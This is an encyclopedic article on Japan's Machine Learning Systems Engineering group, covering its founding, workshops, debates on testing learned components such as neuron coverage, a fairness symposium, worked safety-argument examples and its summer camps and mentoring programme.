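# Workshops, symposia and summer camps of Japan's Machine Learning Systems Engineering group (MLSE)

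## How the group began and what its first meetings discussed, 2017 to mid-2018

Machine Learning Systems Engineering (MLSE) is a special interest group of the Japan Society for Software Science and Technology (JSSST). It brings together software engineers and machine learning specialists who build, test and run systems with learned components, and it meets at seminars, symposia and a yearly summer camp. Its Japanese name is 機械学習工学研究会, roughly "machine learning engineering study group". JSSST lists eight such groups on its page *各研究会の紹介*, on subjects from programming languages to IT education, and names Takeo Imai of the company Idein as MLSE's current chair.

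The group is named after its subject, machine learning systems engineering, which means the methods for specifying, building, testing and running software that gets part of its behaviour from data. The Japanese term 機械学習工学 came from Hiroshi Maruyama of the Tokyo AI company Preferred Networks, according to *AI応用システムの安全性・信頼性を確保する新世代ソフトウェア工学の確立* (2018). The Center for Research and Development Strategy (CRDS), a public think tank within the Japan Science and Technology Agency, published this proposal for a national research effort in the field. Abroad, people more often used "Software 2.0", a phrase from Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla. CRDS considered the two terms nearly equivalent but wrote "AI software engineering" instead, because their definitions were still loose and it did not want to add its own interpretation.

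### The problem

To build an alarm for an overheating machine in a plant, an engineer would conventionally decide what counts as abnormal, such as a sensor reading above 90°C, and write that condition into the program. With machine learning, the engineer instead supplies examples of normal and abnormal operation, and a training procedure derives the condition from them. CRDS, which gives this example, calls the first approach deductive and the second inductive.

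Engineers have long organised development around the V-model, working down from requirements through design to code, then back up through tests of single units, combined units and the whole system. This approach depends on a system's functions dividing into parts, and on good parts adding up to a good whole. A learned component fits it badly, because adding a single item to the training data can alter the component's behaviour everywhere. Engineers call this CACE, short for "changing anything changes everything". A team therefore cannot test one part of a learned component and assume that it will behave the same way after retraining.

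In an invented example, a factory trains a detector to find scratched parts in photographs, and the detector gives the right answer on 97 of 100 test images. The factory learns less from this score than it might think. Even if the images are a fair random sample of what the camera will photograph, the score is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 91 and 99 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If only three of the hundred parts had scratches, a program that passed every part would also score 97. The score also doesn't show how the detector will perform under a new lamp, with a new supplier's metal, or on a kind of scratch that nobody photographed. And if the team adds fifty new pictures and retrains, the score may rise to 98 even though the new version misjudges some parts that the old one judged correctly.

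No document settles these matters, because nobody wrote a full description of what a scratch looks like. The factory needed machine learning mainly because its engineers couldn't write one.

A test oracle is whatever a software tester uses to judge whether an output is correct. For a payroll program, the oracle is the tax rules. For the detector, it is a human inspector's label, and the inspector has labelled the hundred test images but none of next week's. Shin Nakajima, a professor at the National Institute of Informatics (NII) in Tokyo, centred a research summary, NII's *機械学習ソフトウェアの品質* (2018), on the problem that it is hard to test for defects at all when the correct value is unknown. In 2017 he had also written about a partial remedy, metamorphic testing, in which the tester changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect and compares the two outputs. Mirroring the photograph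 of a scratched part, for example, should not change the verdict. The method needs no label, but it catches only inconsistency, so a detector that misses the same scratch in both pictures still passes.

Quality assurance is the wider job of showing that a system meets stated requirements, before and during use. In *編集にあたって*, their editors' introduction to a magazine issue on the field, Nogayama and Maruyama (2019) describe recognition accuracy that falls in operation even after thorough training and testing, and inputs that begin to differ from the training data. They write that one could pass misrecognised cases to a person or another system, but ask how anyone would detect those cases. Engineers now group much of this work under MLOps, the practices for deploying, monitoring and retraining models in service. CRDS's *AIソフトウェア工学* (2023) lists the term among the field's keywords.

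At the time, Fuyuki Ishikawa, one of MLSE's founders, was working on safety arguments, which are structured cases that link a claim that a system is acceptably safe to the evidence for that claim. NII (2019) presented a closely related example, an argument for the dependability of an image recognition function. It breaks the overall claim down into smaller claims about known weaknesses, such as foggy scenes, and supports each with experimental results and analysis of data from operation. This breakdown is the weak part of the argument, because nobody can be sure that the list of weaknesses is complete, and the list depends on the implementation and on surroundings that change. The argument therefore requires the list to be reassessed as data comes in, whereas a conventional argument might use a fixed list.

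### Miyajima, January 2018

Four people proposed a session on these topics for the Winter Workshop 2018 in Miyajima, whose proceedings the Information Processing Society of Japan published that January. Ishikawa and Nobukazu Yoshioka were software engineering researchers at NII. Imai and Maruyama worked in industry, Imai at LeapMind and Maruyama at Preferred Networks, which he had joined in 2016 after 26 years at IBM's research laboratory in Tokyo, some of them as its director, and then a professorship at the Institute of Statistical Mathematics. The group later sought roughly the same mix of academics and people from industry.

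In the abstract of their three-page paper *機械学習工学*, Ishikawa, Imai and colleagues (2018) wrote that conventional software engineering had been practically useless for machine learning. They said that methods for developing, testing and operating machine learning software did not yet exist, and that development teams were relying on trial and error. They argued that the field needed a new paradigm, which might be called "machine learning engineering". They invited machine learning engineers and software engineers to bring problems, research reports, work in progress or even just ideas they wanted to try. The four wrote this before the session, so it shows what they wanted to discuss but not how participants responded.

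The claim may well have described working life in 2018 accurately, though the abstract offers no survey or failed project in support. As a claim about what older methods *could* do, it looks too strong, and the founders' later statements are milder. By September, Ishikawa was arguing for conventional rules around the most critical parts of a learned system. In the abstract of his 2022 keynote, *Machine Learning Systems Engineering*, Maruyama wrote that the original purpose was to discuss which existing practices carry over and which are missing, which implies that some do carry over. CRDS also took the middle position, that existing methods do not *always* work. In a footnote, it warned against concluding that learned software is inherently less safe, because the code of a learning algorithm is short, which leaves fewer places for bugs, and a trained model responds quickly and at a steady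 speed. On that view, methods suited to the different properties of learned software are missing.

### From a community to a JSSST group

Maruyama dates the launch of the community to 2017, a year before the group had any formal standing. According to CRDS, invited talks, workshops and special sessions on the subject had multiplied in Japan from about the beginning of that year. CRDS held its own workshop on 8 December 2017 and published the proceedings as *機械学習型システム開発へのパラダイム転換*, "the paradigm shift to machine-learning-based system development". A meeting in Miyajima followed a month later.

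MLSE became a JSSST special interest group in April 2018, the same month that another body, the QA4AI consortium, started work on quality assurance for AI products. In May, MLSE held a kickoff symposium that drew more than 500 people, according to CRDS, which read the turnout as a sign of how much interest had been building up. That interpretation suited CRDS, which was making the case for public money in this field, but the turnout was still large for a group one month old. CRDS gives no venue or speakers, and no public programme has come to light, so what people heard there is unknown.

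Masashi Sugiyama, a machine learning theorist from outside the group who directed the RIKEN Center for Advanced Intelligence Project, told an interviewer in NII Today's *New Software Engineering for Machine Learning* (2018) that MLSE had invited him to a meeting "the other day" and that the enthusiasm of the people there had struck him. He did not name the meeting, which may have been the symposium. He welcomed the invitation because his centre had few software engineering researchers, and because engineers who implement an algorithm find problems that lead theorists to revise it.

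Over 70 per cent of the participants came from companies, according to Yoshioka's essay *機械学習のための新しいソフトウエア工学* (2018) in the Japanese edition of NII Today. This mattered to him because companies had been drifting away from software engineering meetings, and academics who lose touch with them may end up solving problems that do not occur. At MLSE, researchers could hear directly from people who were stuck. Yoshioka acknowledged that the group had so far mainly shared and sorted the problems that developers had met, and that researchers had yet to show that they could contribute.

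A questionnaire from June and July 2018 gives a similar picture. NII counted 278 valid answers, with 31 per cent from manufacturing, 23 per cent from software companies and another 23 per cent from information processing and services. The organisers had sent it to the MLSE community, other research groups and mailing lists for data scientists, and had shared it on social media, so these shares describe the respondents rather than MLSE's membership. Manufacturing's first place is notable because makers of physical products are accountable for what they sell in a way that the operator of a website's recommendation feature mostly is not.

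### Ishikawa's reasons

Ishikawa also began with product liability when Keiichi Murayama, a commentator at the newspaper Nikkei, interviewed him for NII Today in September 2018. Tools and libraries had made it easy to build *something* with machine learning, Ishikawa said, but not to put it on the market and take responsibility for it. Software developers used to know by convention when they had done enough for society to accept the product and for themselves to feel they had done a proper job, but he said those conventions were now "all up in the air".

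Much of the interview concerns contracts. With a tax program, client and developer can agree on what the system will do, what that is worth and so what it should cost. With a learned system, nobody can say how accurate it will be until it is built. If the factory owner asks for the scratch detector to be 99 per cent accurate, an honest contractor can only offer to try. And since no such system is right every time, the client can always complain later that the accuracy is too low.

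The common way around this was a proof of concept, a trial version built before the real project, but Ishikawa saw problems there too. In the Japanese text, he uses the phrase "PoC貧乏" ("proof-of-concept poverty") for something he saw happening everywhere. In the English edition, he says only that "too much effort" sometimes goes into the trial. A successful trial may not mean much either, because a system that does well on trial data can do badly on real data, and some engineers start to worry at that point.

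Ishikawa's remedies were only partly technical. Developers needed tools for discussing these issues with clients and ways of organising the information. Users and funders needed to accept that machine learning makes mistakes. If a self-driving car had an accident before the public had reached some shared understanding of the technology, he argued, both the reaction and the regulation could be excessive. This arguably puts too much of the burden on the public. In the same issue, Nakajima took a stricter position and would have limited machine learning to an advisory role wherever a fault could kill people. For critical parts, Ishikawa proposed rule-based safeguards, with learned and conventional components each doing what they do best. He was most impressed by machine learning's ability to handle wishes too vague to put into words, which is also why the specification is missing.

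He described himself and his fellow organisers as facilitators who would provide a forum, hold study sessions, introduce research from overseas and put together feature articles for magazines. He expected most participants to be engineers and researchers from companies.

### The group's topics

MLSE took a broad view of its subject from the start. Maruyama describes it as ranging from requirements, through testing and quality assurance, tools and computing infrastructure, to operation and management. The articles that Ishikawa had promised describe this range in more detail. Leading members of the group wrote them, and they appeared in January 2019 in the issue of the Information Processing Society's magazine that Nogayama and Maruyama introduced.

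After an overview of where machine learning and software engineering meet, one article describes the procedures and tools for each phase of a project, from proposal to development to operation. Another, on testing and verification, explains why quality is hard to assure and presents the approaches then in common use. The article on security and privacy discusses attackers who exploit the uncertainty that a learned component brings into a system. Another discusses how the people who prepare the data, train the model and use the result can each exchange information with the system more accurately. The last covers project management, including points to check so that a project runs safely and the kind of organisation it needs.

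In their introduction, the two editors compare the situation with the software crisis about 50 years earlier, when programs ran over budget, were finished late or never, and worked badly. Engineers overcame that crisis by slowly learning how to gather requirements, write code, run projects and check quality, and the editors expected machine learning engineers to do the same. The comparison is encouraging, but it suggests that progress will take a long time. It is less clear that the comparison holds for the test oracle, since engineers in the earlier crisis could, at least in principle, write down what a correct program should do.

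## Seminars, symposia and the international workshop, from 2018 on

In December 2018, MLSE held two meetings on consecutive days: an afternoon seminar at NII in Tokyo and the first International Workshop on Machine Learning Systems Engineering (iMLSE) in Nara. The foreign guests at both were Giuliano Antoniol and Foutse Khomh of Polytechnique Montréal, who had founded a similar Canadian initiative, SEMLA (Software Engineering for Machine Learning Applications).

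### Tokyo and Nara, December 2018

The Tokyo seminar, on 3 December, lasted two hours and was in English without interpretation. MLSE's announcement lists three invited talks and names Smart SE, a training programme for working engineers led by Waseda University, as co-host. Antoniol reported on SEMLA's first symposium, where the topics included accuracy, testing, industrial uses and the "rift" between machine learning and software engineering researchers. SEMLA (2018) had much the same aims as MLSE: bringing the two groups of researchers together, agreeing on the open problems and working out which tools would help them communicate.

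Khomh spoke about the growth of open-source machine learning frameworks on the code-sharing site GitHub. The third speaker, Hongyu Zhang of the University of Newcastle in Australia, instead described how deep learning can help programmers search old code for parts to reuse. This is useful for writing conventional software but not for testing learned components.

The Nara workshop took place the next day alongside the Asia-Pacific Software Engineering Conference (APSEC). Ishikawa and Yoshioka organised it with the two Canadian guests. iMLSE's *1st International Workshop on Machine Learning Systems Engineering* (2018) gave several failures as reasons for meeting, including the Uber self-driving car that hit a pedestrian. The car's sensors had detected her, but the software reportedly treated the detection as a false positive and did not react right away. The crash is a good example for systems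 engineers because a more accurate sensor might not have helped, and someone also has to decide what the rest of the car should do with an uncertain detection.

Ishikawa, Khomh and colleagues (2018) report in *Summary of iMLSE-18* that the workshop received only three papers by the deadline and that the committee accepted two, after at least three reviewers had read each submission. In one of the accepted papers, Naoto Sato and three co-authors, including Hideto Ogawa of Hitachi, proposed a simplified way to evaluate how additional training influences a neural network, a problem the factory has whenever it retrains its scratch detector.

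The other paper, by Maruyama, was about guaranteeing that a network's outputs stay within a feasible region, the set of values the designer accepts. For example, a network that steers a vehicle might have to keep the wheel angle between −30 and 30 degrees. If its last step maps every number into that range, the limit holds for every possible input and needs no testing, although the network can still steer in the wrong direction.

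Two other talks had no papers. Junji Hashimoto showed a way to draw a program's data flow in plain text characters. Imai asked what "equivalent" should mean for a deep learning compiler, which translates a trained network into code for a particular chip. Requiring identical outputs is too strict, because computers round numbers as they calculate, and changing the order of a sum can change its last digits. On most machines, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. A compiler that reorders sums this way is usually still correct. But a loose tolerance isn't necessarily safe either, because if the detector rejects parts that score above 0.6, one version will reject this part and the other will accept it.

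Tokumoto of Fujitsu, Ogawa and Maruyama then presented problems from industry, including testing, quality assurance and the attitudes of research communities. Many in the audience were new to the field, and participants kept returning to the questions of why existing methods could not be applied and exactly what their limits were. The organisers concluded that there was "no common consensus" on how the field differed from classical software engineering, or on what the nature of machine learning made impossible. Eleven months earlier, in the Miyajima abstract, two of these organisers had called conventional methods practically useless. The Nara report is much more cautious, though it lists the topics discussed without attributing views to anyone.

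### Neuron coverage

Jianjun Zhao, a professor at Kyushu University, gave the iMLSE keynote, "Towards Testing of Deep Learning Systems". The organisers wrote that it led to a discussion of testing but did not record what Zhao argued. Zhao's research group was then working on coverage, a measure of how much of a system a set of tests exercises.

Programmers have long measured coverage in conventional software by counting the lines or branches that the tests reach. If a payroll program has a branch for employees over 65 and no test includes such an employee, a bug in that branch will go unnoticed, and the count exposes this gap. The count is almost useless for a neural network, because every picture passes through essentially the same lines of code and only the numbers inside the network differ.

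A neural network consists of layers of small arithmetic units called neurons. Each takes numbers from the layer before, weights them, adds them up and passes on a result. To measure neuron coverage, a tester chooses a threshold and calculates the percentage of neurons whose output exceeds it for at least one test input. Suppose the scratch detector has ten neurons, though a real one might have many thousands. If the tests activate six of them, coverage is 60 per cent. If a new picture activates two more, coverage rises to 80 per cent. Coverage doesn't measure whether the detector's output for that picture was correct, so the tester still needs an oracle to check it.

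Neuron coverage comes from *DeepXplore* (2017), by Kexin Pei, Yinzhi Cao and colleagues, who combined it with a partial substitute for the oracle. They gave the same input to several networks trained for the same job and looked for disagreement. If two scratch detectors reject a part and a third passes it, at least one of them is wrong, and an engineer can examine the picture. Their program altered pictures step by step to increase both the disagreement and the number of activated neurons. The method cannot find a mistake that all the networks share, which matters when they have learned from similar data.

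Ten neurons that are each on or off have 1,024 possible combinations, but two pictures can be enough for full coverage if one activates seven neurons and the other activates the remaining three. The score also depends on the threshold, since a lower one makes more neurons count as activated. Lei Ma, Zhao and colleagues therefore proposed finer measures in *DeepGauge* (2018). One records the range of each neuron's output during training, divides it into equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. If a neuron's output ran from 0 to 5 in training and this range is divided into five sections, three test pictures that produce 0.4, 1.7 and 1.9 reach two of them, or 40 per cent. Other measures count outputs outside the training range, where a network may be handling unfamiliar input.

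MLSE invited Ma, then an assistant professor at Kyushu, to lecture at NII on 26 April 2019. According to MLSE's *Software Testing of Deep Learning System* (2019), the lecture was in English, with questions welcome in Japanese, and covered conventional testing, how testing differs for deep learning, current best practice and future trends. In the abstract, Ma cited accidents involving Tesla and Uber cars and hidden commands that manipulated the voice assistants Siri and Alexa, and called quality assurance for deep learning "still at a very early stage".

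The organisers added seats ten days before the lecture. They charged admission, payable in advance through PayPal, but let in volunteers who helped set up the room for free. They also looked for a company to provide a standing lunch. In return, the company could hand out leaflets and send up to three people without charge. A year after its formal start, MLSE was funding its meetings partly as commercial technology events do.

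Researchers were already questioning whether high coverage helps to find faults. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Zenan Li and colleagues argued that the faults reported in high-coverage testing probably came from searching for altered pictures that would fool the network. Such pictures turn up almost everywhere, whatever the coverage. Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the idea more directly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They added a term that rewarded higher coverage to existing methods for generating misleading inputs. The resulting tests found fewer defects and looked less natural, and the networks' answers to them were more skewed towards particular classes.

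This is strong evidence against using neuron coverage as a target, but it doesn't rule out a more modest use. If pictures from the production line regularly activate neurons that no test picture activated, the factory has reason to suspect that its tests are too narrow. A high score, though, is very weak evidence that the detector works.

### Shonan and the fairness symposium

In October 2019, Ishikawa, Khomh and Maruyama continued the Nara discussion at a four-day meeting in Shonan Village Center, south of Tokyo. Attendance was by invitation only, and the organisers directed everyone else to a symposium in Tokyo afterwards. Shonan Meeting's *Software Engineering for Machine Learning Systems* (2019) describes a mixture of short talks, statements from industry and group discussions. The discussions were planned as a variant of the "world café", in which people talk in small groups and then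 change tables. The organisers prepared a few topics and let the participants choose the rest. This seems sensible, because researchers in the field had just failed to agree on what was new about it.

MLSE's next public event was a symposium on fairness, which it held with the ethics committee of the Japan Society for Artificial Intelligence and a machine learning group of the Institute of Electronics, Information and Communication Engineers. The three bodies had issued a joint statement on 10 December 2019. The symposium took place in Tokyo's Hitotsubashi Hall on the evening of 9 January 2020 and was free, with no registration. The Japan Society for Artificial Intelligence lists talks by Toshihiro Kamishima on machine learning and fairness, Osamu Sakura on technology in society and Arisa Ema on the responsibilities of scientific communities, followed by a panel discussion with the three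 speakers. Maruyama was the contact for the event.

The Japan Society for Artificial Intelligence's *Statement on Machine Learning and Fairness* (2019) mainly says that machine learning is "nothing more than a tool" and that machine learning researchers are committed to improving fairness. The organisers' opening slides list the events that prompted it. They include Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company shut down in 2016 after it made offensive remarks, and the recruitment system that Amazon abandoned because it disadvantaged women. The last event before the statement is from November 2019, when a self-described "AI researcher" blamed machine learning for their own discriminatory remarks. It was worth replying that people decide whether and how to use the technology, although calling machine learning a tool can sound like an excuse without this background.

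The "tool" argument is weaker as a general account of responsibility. A recruiter who buys a ranking system usually can't see what it has learned, so the people who chose the data and the objective bear much of the responsibility. The statement partly allows for this. It explains that predictions based on a biased past may carry the bias forward, and that people may have to intervene to get fair outcomes. It assigns this task to engineers, managers, users and society as well as researchers.

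The statement's observation that fairness can be defined mathematically in many ways is more useful to an engineer. Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups apply for jobs, and that 50 in the first group and 20 in the second are qualified. A perfectly accurate system selects those 70 people. It treats qualified applicants from both groups equally by accepting all of them, but it accepts half of one group and a fifth of the other. To equalise the acceptance rates while still filling 70 jobs, the employer would have to take 35 people from each group, rejecting 15 qualified people from the first and accepting 15 unqualified people from the second. Better training cannot satisfy both definitions while the groups have different numbers of qualified applicants, so the employer has to choose between them, and mathematics cannot settle which is right. The figures for who is "qualified" may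 also come from unfair past decisions.

According to the slides, the three bodies wrote "machine learning" rather than "artificial intelligence" because the broader term could mean systems of hand-written rules, automatic machines, systems that learn from data or imaginary machines with human traits. The organisers thought that discussing all four at once would be meaningless.

### The later workshops

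The second international workshop took place online on 1 December 2020, again with APSEC, which had been due to meet in Singapore. Ma, Hironori Washizaki of Waseda University and Amel Bennaceur of the Open University in Britain joined the organisers. iMLSE (2020) invited research papers and accounts of industrial experience of up to ten pages, as well as shorter papers and tool demonstrations. People could also propose a talk with an abstract of up to 500 words, which would not appear in the proceedings. This option suited engineers who had a problem to describe but lacked the time or permission to write a paper about it.

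By the third workshop, also held online, in December 2021, the programme had grown from two papers to six. The subject had also shifted, as IEEE's *2021 28th Asia-Pacific Software Engineering Conference Workshops* (2021) shows. Three of the six papers were about requirements, which define what a system should do: a survey of the field, a review of the role of data in requirements for face recognition, and a scheme for integrating the requirements of a machine learning system. Another presented a reference model for agile development, in which a team works in short cycles and shows the client a result after each. The other two described tools: FAILS, for assessing risk in machine learning systems, and Qunomon, for evaluating the quality of models.

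None of the six titles mentions neuron coverage. One year's programme is weak evidence of a trend, but the emphasis on requirements makes sense, because a test can show that the scratch detector is good enough only if somebody has decided what "good enough" means. Ishikawa's complaints about contracts in 2018 were largely about the lack of such decisions.

### The working groups and a safety argument

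Between events, smaller teams within MLSE studied particular problems, including fairness, infrastructure and operation, development processes and safety. Their work is hard to separate from that of individual members. The fairness statement, for instance, was issued in the name of MLSE as a whole, and the paper on agile development has four named authors, including Hironori Takeuchi of Musashi University, who sat on the workshop's steering committee. In April 2022, a member, Rick Kobayashi, also shared Japanese extracts from a US National Institute of Standards and Technology report on bias in AI, in three instalments (MLSE, 2022).

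The operations group was apparently still active in July 2025, when a member listed it. In *AI工学特論*, lecture slides for a course outside MLSE, Asei Sugiyama (2025) introduces MLOps as DevOps for machine learning. In DevOps, the same people develop and run software, with small and frequent releases. Sugiyama traces DevOps back through agile and lean methods to the Toyota Production System and its principle of eliminating waste. For the scratch detector, MLOps might mean that inspectors check a random sample of its results every week, that a drop in accuracy triggers retraining, and that the old version stays available in case the new one is worse. In *MLSE WG開設申請書*, Maruyama (2024) applied to open another working group, on optimisation.

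A safety argument has to combine requirements, test results and monitoring. In an invented example that continues the case of the scratch detector, the parts go into brakes, and a scratch can grow into a crack. The factory claims that at most one part in 10,000 will be scratched and still get past the detector. It supports this with four smaller claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
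|---|---|---|
| At most 1 per cent of parts arrive scratched | Inspectors' records from the past year | A worn machine upstream could raise the rate |
| The detector misses at most 1 per cent of scratched parts | It caught all 300 scratched parts in a test | The test leaves some statistical uncertainty, and inspectors may have mislabelled parts |
| The test parts resemble those on the line | The factory collected them over several months, from every supplier | A new kind of scratch may appear |
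| The camera and lighting stay as they were in the test | A fixed rule stops the line if the pictures become too dark or too bright | The rule catches only changes that somebody thought to measure |

The first two sub-claims give the overall figure, since 1 per cent of 1 per cent is one in 10,000. The test needs 300 scratched parts because a detector that missed 1 per cent of them would have only about a 4.9 per cent chance (0.99^300) of catching all 300. If the detector does catch them all, the factory can say, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, that the true miss rate is below 1 per cent. A test that allowed for one miss would need 473 scratched parts. Finding even 300 takes a lot of work, because with one scratched part in a hundred, inspectors have to look through about 30,000 parts.

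All of this evidence applies to one version of the detector. After retraining, the factory has to run the test again, and it can't count any of the 300 parts whose pictures have gone into the training data. Frequent retraining looks like good practice in operations, but it makes the safety argument harder to maintain. The last two sub-claims are the least certain, and more testing in advance would do little to make them more certain. The factory's operations team has to keep checking them for as long as the detector is in use.

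### The 2022 keynote

Maruyama gave MLSE's own assessment of its first five years in an hour-long keynote at APSEC on 7 December 2022. In the abstract, Maruyama promised to revisit the group's original goals and discuss what it had and had not achieved. Maruyama did not specify there which goals the group had met, or whether it had come any closer to the consensus that was missing in Nara four years earlier.

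## The summer camp from its first year to 2026

MLSE's longest regular meeting is its summer camp (夏合宿), with several days of talks, posters and discussion. The word 合宿 literally means "lodging together", and sports teams and university laboratories use it for trips where members train or study away from home.

There is much less public information about the camps than about the symposia. Web searches for 2018, 2019, 2022, 2023, 2025 and 2026 found no programme or participant's report, and 2020, 2021 and 2024 have not been searched. Even the year of the first camp is therefore uncertain, as are the venues, invited speakers, attendance and whether people met in person or online. Without programmes, nobody can tell whether talks shifted from testing or quality assurance to MLOps, safety or large language models. The best evidence is an announcement for the 2022 camp and plans for two camps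 in 2025.

### The 2022 camp

MLSE scheduled its 2022 camp for 30 June to 2 July, according to Kobayashi and Imai (2022), a digest of messages the two members had posted in the group's online chat. Imai's message of 15 April is mostly about MLSE Early Birds, a mentoring programme that was part of the camp.

Applications to speak in Early Birds were due by 23 May through the camp's page on EasyChair, a website that conferences use to collect and review papers. The organisers planned to send acceptances on 30 May, a month before the camp. Imai strongly urged all speakers, in Early Birds or not, to present a poster as well.

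Imai gave no reason for this, but the two formats suit different questions. The whole room hears each question after a talk, so an engineer may be reluctant to describe an employer's failed project in front of competitors. At a poster, the engineer can speak to the author alone, and anyone who got lost during the talk can ask the author to explain it again.

### MLSE Early Birds

The programme's goal was to get more papers from Japan into international conferences. Imai meant papers with machine learning as their application, for conferences on software engineering, programming languages or computer systems, or for conferences that combine fields, such as MLSys, which covers both computer systems and machine learning. MLSE knew from its own events that such papers could be scarce, since the Nara workshop had attracted only three by its deadline.

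Part of the difficulty is probably that each field's reviewers look for different things. Suppose the factory's engineers write a program that compares each retrained scratch detector with the previous version. After one retraining, the program shows that the new version has corrected three mistakes and made two new ones. The engineers think other factories could use the program, so they write a paper about it.

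A software engineering reviewer may object that programmers have rerun old tests after every change for decades, and ask what is new. A machine learning reviewer may ask whether the same two mistakes appear when the engineers repeat the training from a different random starting point, because if they don't, they may be due to chance. A systems reviewer may ask how long the comparison takes on a million pictures. The engineers could have answered these reasonable questions before submitting if they had known to expect them, but at an ordinary conference they might first hear them when their paper is rejected.

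Early Birds offered such authors either or both of two kinds of help. To get written comments, they had to submit a paper, in any state, by 19 May. Several mentors would read it and return comments by 23 June, a week before the camp. The mentors were to advise only on how to get the paper into an international conference, not to accept or reject it. MLSE planned no proceedings and promised not to publish the papers.

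The other route was a talk at the camp. Speakers had 15 minutes to present research intended for an international conference, and everyone present then had up to 30 minutes to discuss how to get the work accepted. Most conferences allow only a few minutes of questions after a longer talk. Speakers did not have to write a paper first, but anyone who also wanted written comments had to apply for both by 19 May. A three-hour session has room for only four talks with full discussions, which may be why talks went through an acceptance step and papers did not.

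The dates fitted the deadlines of at least one conference, APSEC 2022, which MLSE planned to support as a partner organisation. Imai passed on its call for papers on the same day. Abstracts of full research papers were due on 29 June and the papers themselves on 6 July. An author who received comments on 23 June had 13 days to revise, only four of them after the camp ended. That is enough time to rewrite an introduction, but probably not to run a new experiment. APSEC's five-page track for early results was more realistic. Its deadline was 5 September, so the factory's engineers could have spent July repeating their training runs and August writing.

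APSEC refused papers that another venue had already accepted for publication or was still reviewing. A paper from Early Birds should still have been eligible, because it was not published and the mentors finished with it before APSEC's deadline. The promise not to publish also let engineers get advice on unfinished work without making their employers' data public.

It is unknown whether any of this led to published papers. No paper is known to have come out of Early Birds, but this is weak evidence that the programme failed, because without proceedings or a list of participants there is almost no way to trace one. The most likely clue would be an acknowledgement of the mentors in a later paper, and nobody has yet searched for one.

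The Early Birds programme mainly helped people who already had a research result and wanted to publish it. Yoshioka had worried in 2018 that researchers had yet to show what they could contribute, and more accepted papers would partly address that concern. But a conference paper would help a company engineer whose detector had stopped working only indirectly, if at all.

### The mentors

Kobayashi and Imai list the 13 mentors who had agreed to take part by mid-April, sorted by field and with their employers.

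| Field | University | Public institute | Company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Software engineering | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Programming languages | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Computer systems | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 3 | 3 | 13 |

The three mentors from a public institute all worked at NII. The three companies, Idein, Fujitsu Laboratories and Preferred Networks, supplied one mentor each. Kyushu University supplied two, and Tsukuba, Osaka, Ritsumeikan, Kyoto and Tokyo one each.

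Only four of the 13 were machine learning specialists, which suited the target conferences, since most of them were in the other three fields. Some of the mentors also had experience organising conferences. Norihiro Yoshida of Ritsumeikan co-chaired APSEC's track on software engineering in practice that year, and Susumu Tokumoto of Fujitsu was the conference's financial chair.

The list of mentors is a poor guide to who attended the camp. Companies employed fewer than a quarter of them, whereas in 2018 Yoshioka put companies' share of MLSE's participants at over 70 per cent. The difference doesn't show that companies had lost interest, because the mentors' role was to explain how to get a paper accepted, and most people who can do that are academics. An engineer who runs a model in service but has never written a paper might still contribute a great deal at a camp.

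The organisers also seem to have asked people they knew. One mentor was Ishikawa, whom NII Today had named as MLSE's chair in 2018. Including him, five of the 13 mentors worked at an organisation that employed one of the group's four founders, or had done so in 2018. Some mentors may not have gone to the camp, since they could write their comments from anywhere.

### A winter camp and a proposal on optimisation

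By 2025, MLSE was also holding a winter camp. In his application for the optimisation working group, dated 31 October 2024, Maruyama named the group 最適化の深化 ("deepening optimisation"). He wanted to recruit its core members at the winter camp in February and give it half a day at the summer camp in July.

Optimisation means searching for the best of the available choices. An engineer usually writes down an objective function f, which scores every choice x, and a set S of permitted choices, then looks for the x in S with the highest f(x). Suppose the factory has to set the speed of its production line. A faster line makes more parts but blurs the photographs, so the detector makes more mistakes, which cost money. If a speed of x parts per minute earns 10x − 0.1x², in some unit of money, the best speed is 50, which earns 250. If a safety rule limits the speed to 40, the best permitted speed is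 40, which earns 240.

Without a formula, the engineer can only try a speed, measure the profit and try another. This is black-box optimisation, which works well as long as the problem stays the same. But suppose that halfway through the search the factory's customers double what they charge for each missed scratch, and the profit becomes 10x − 0.2x². The best speed is now 25, which earns 125. If the search had already settled on 50, the factory would earn nothing.

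Maruyama also wanted searches that could change the problem itself. While trying out speeds, the engineers might realise that a second camera would remove the blur. A program that searches only within S could not find this solution, because S does not include a second camera. He argued that finding truly new knowledge requires a framework that allows this kind of step.

He began with large language models, writing that they had matched people in their use of language but basically imitated the past, so finding anything new would require better search methods. This premise was disputable even in 2024 and is weaker now. A language model that proposes thousands of answers, paired with a program that tests them, is already searching, and its results may be new even if each proposal resembles something in the training data. But the argument about changing problems doesn't depend on the premise.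 Someone still has to decide what the testing program should count as a good answer, and that decision may need to change as the results come in.

In the application, Maruyama also wrote that existing frameworks for optimisation *cannot* handle an objective or a set of choices that changes during the search. That is too strong, since his own reading list includes control theory, in which engineers keep adjusting a running system as they measure it, and dynamic constraint satisfaction, in which the rules for an acceptable answer change while a program is working on it. In a later text for the summer camp, the claim is only that such problems get little attention in existing frameworks, which is much easier to defend.

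The group would first sort these older ideas into a taxonomy. Maruyama then wanted to draw on psychology, sociology, law and ecology for ways of adapting to unpredictable surroundings. He also wanted to propose a new kind of search problem and publish a paper or book as a reference for others in the field. For March to May 2025 he planned study sessions with outside experts, including a legal scholar from Hitotsubashi University and a researcher from the National Institute of Genetics. The surviving copy of the application marks two sessions as done, one on mathematical optimisation with a speaker from the company Recruit and one on drug discovery with a speaker from Preferred Networks.

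This was quite different from the testing and contract problems that MLSE had started with. But it was one member's proposal, so it doesn't show what the rest of the camp's programme covered.

The summer camp mattered to such a project because of MLSE's rules for working groups, which accompany the application. The steering committee reviews the groups every year, with the camp as the dividing line, and can shut down any that have too little to show. Each group needs a goal it can plausibly reach within three years, and it closes once it has done so. A new group gets no money until the next financial year, which begins in April, and its organisers must apply for it in about January. The committee can also stop any work that serves only one person or company, such as advertising a product.

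### What followed in 2025 and 2026

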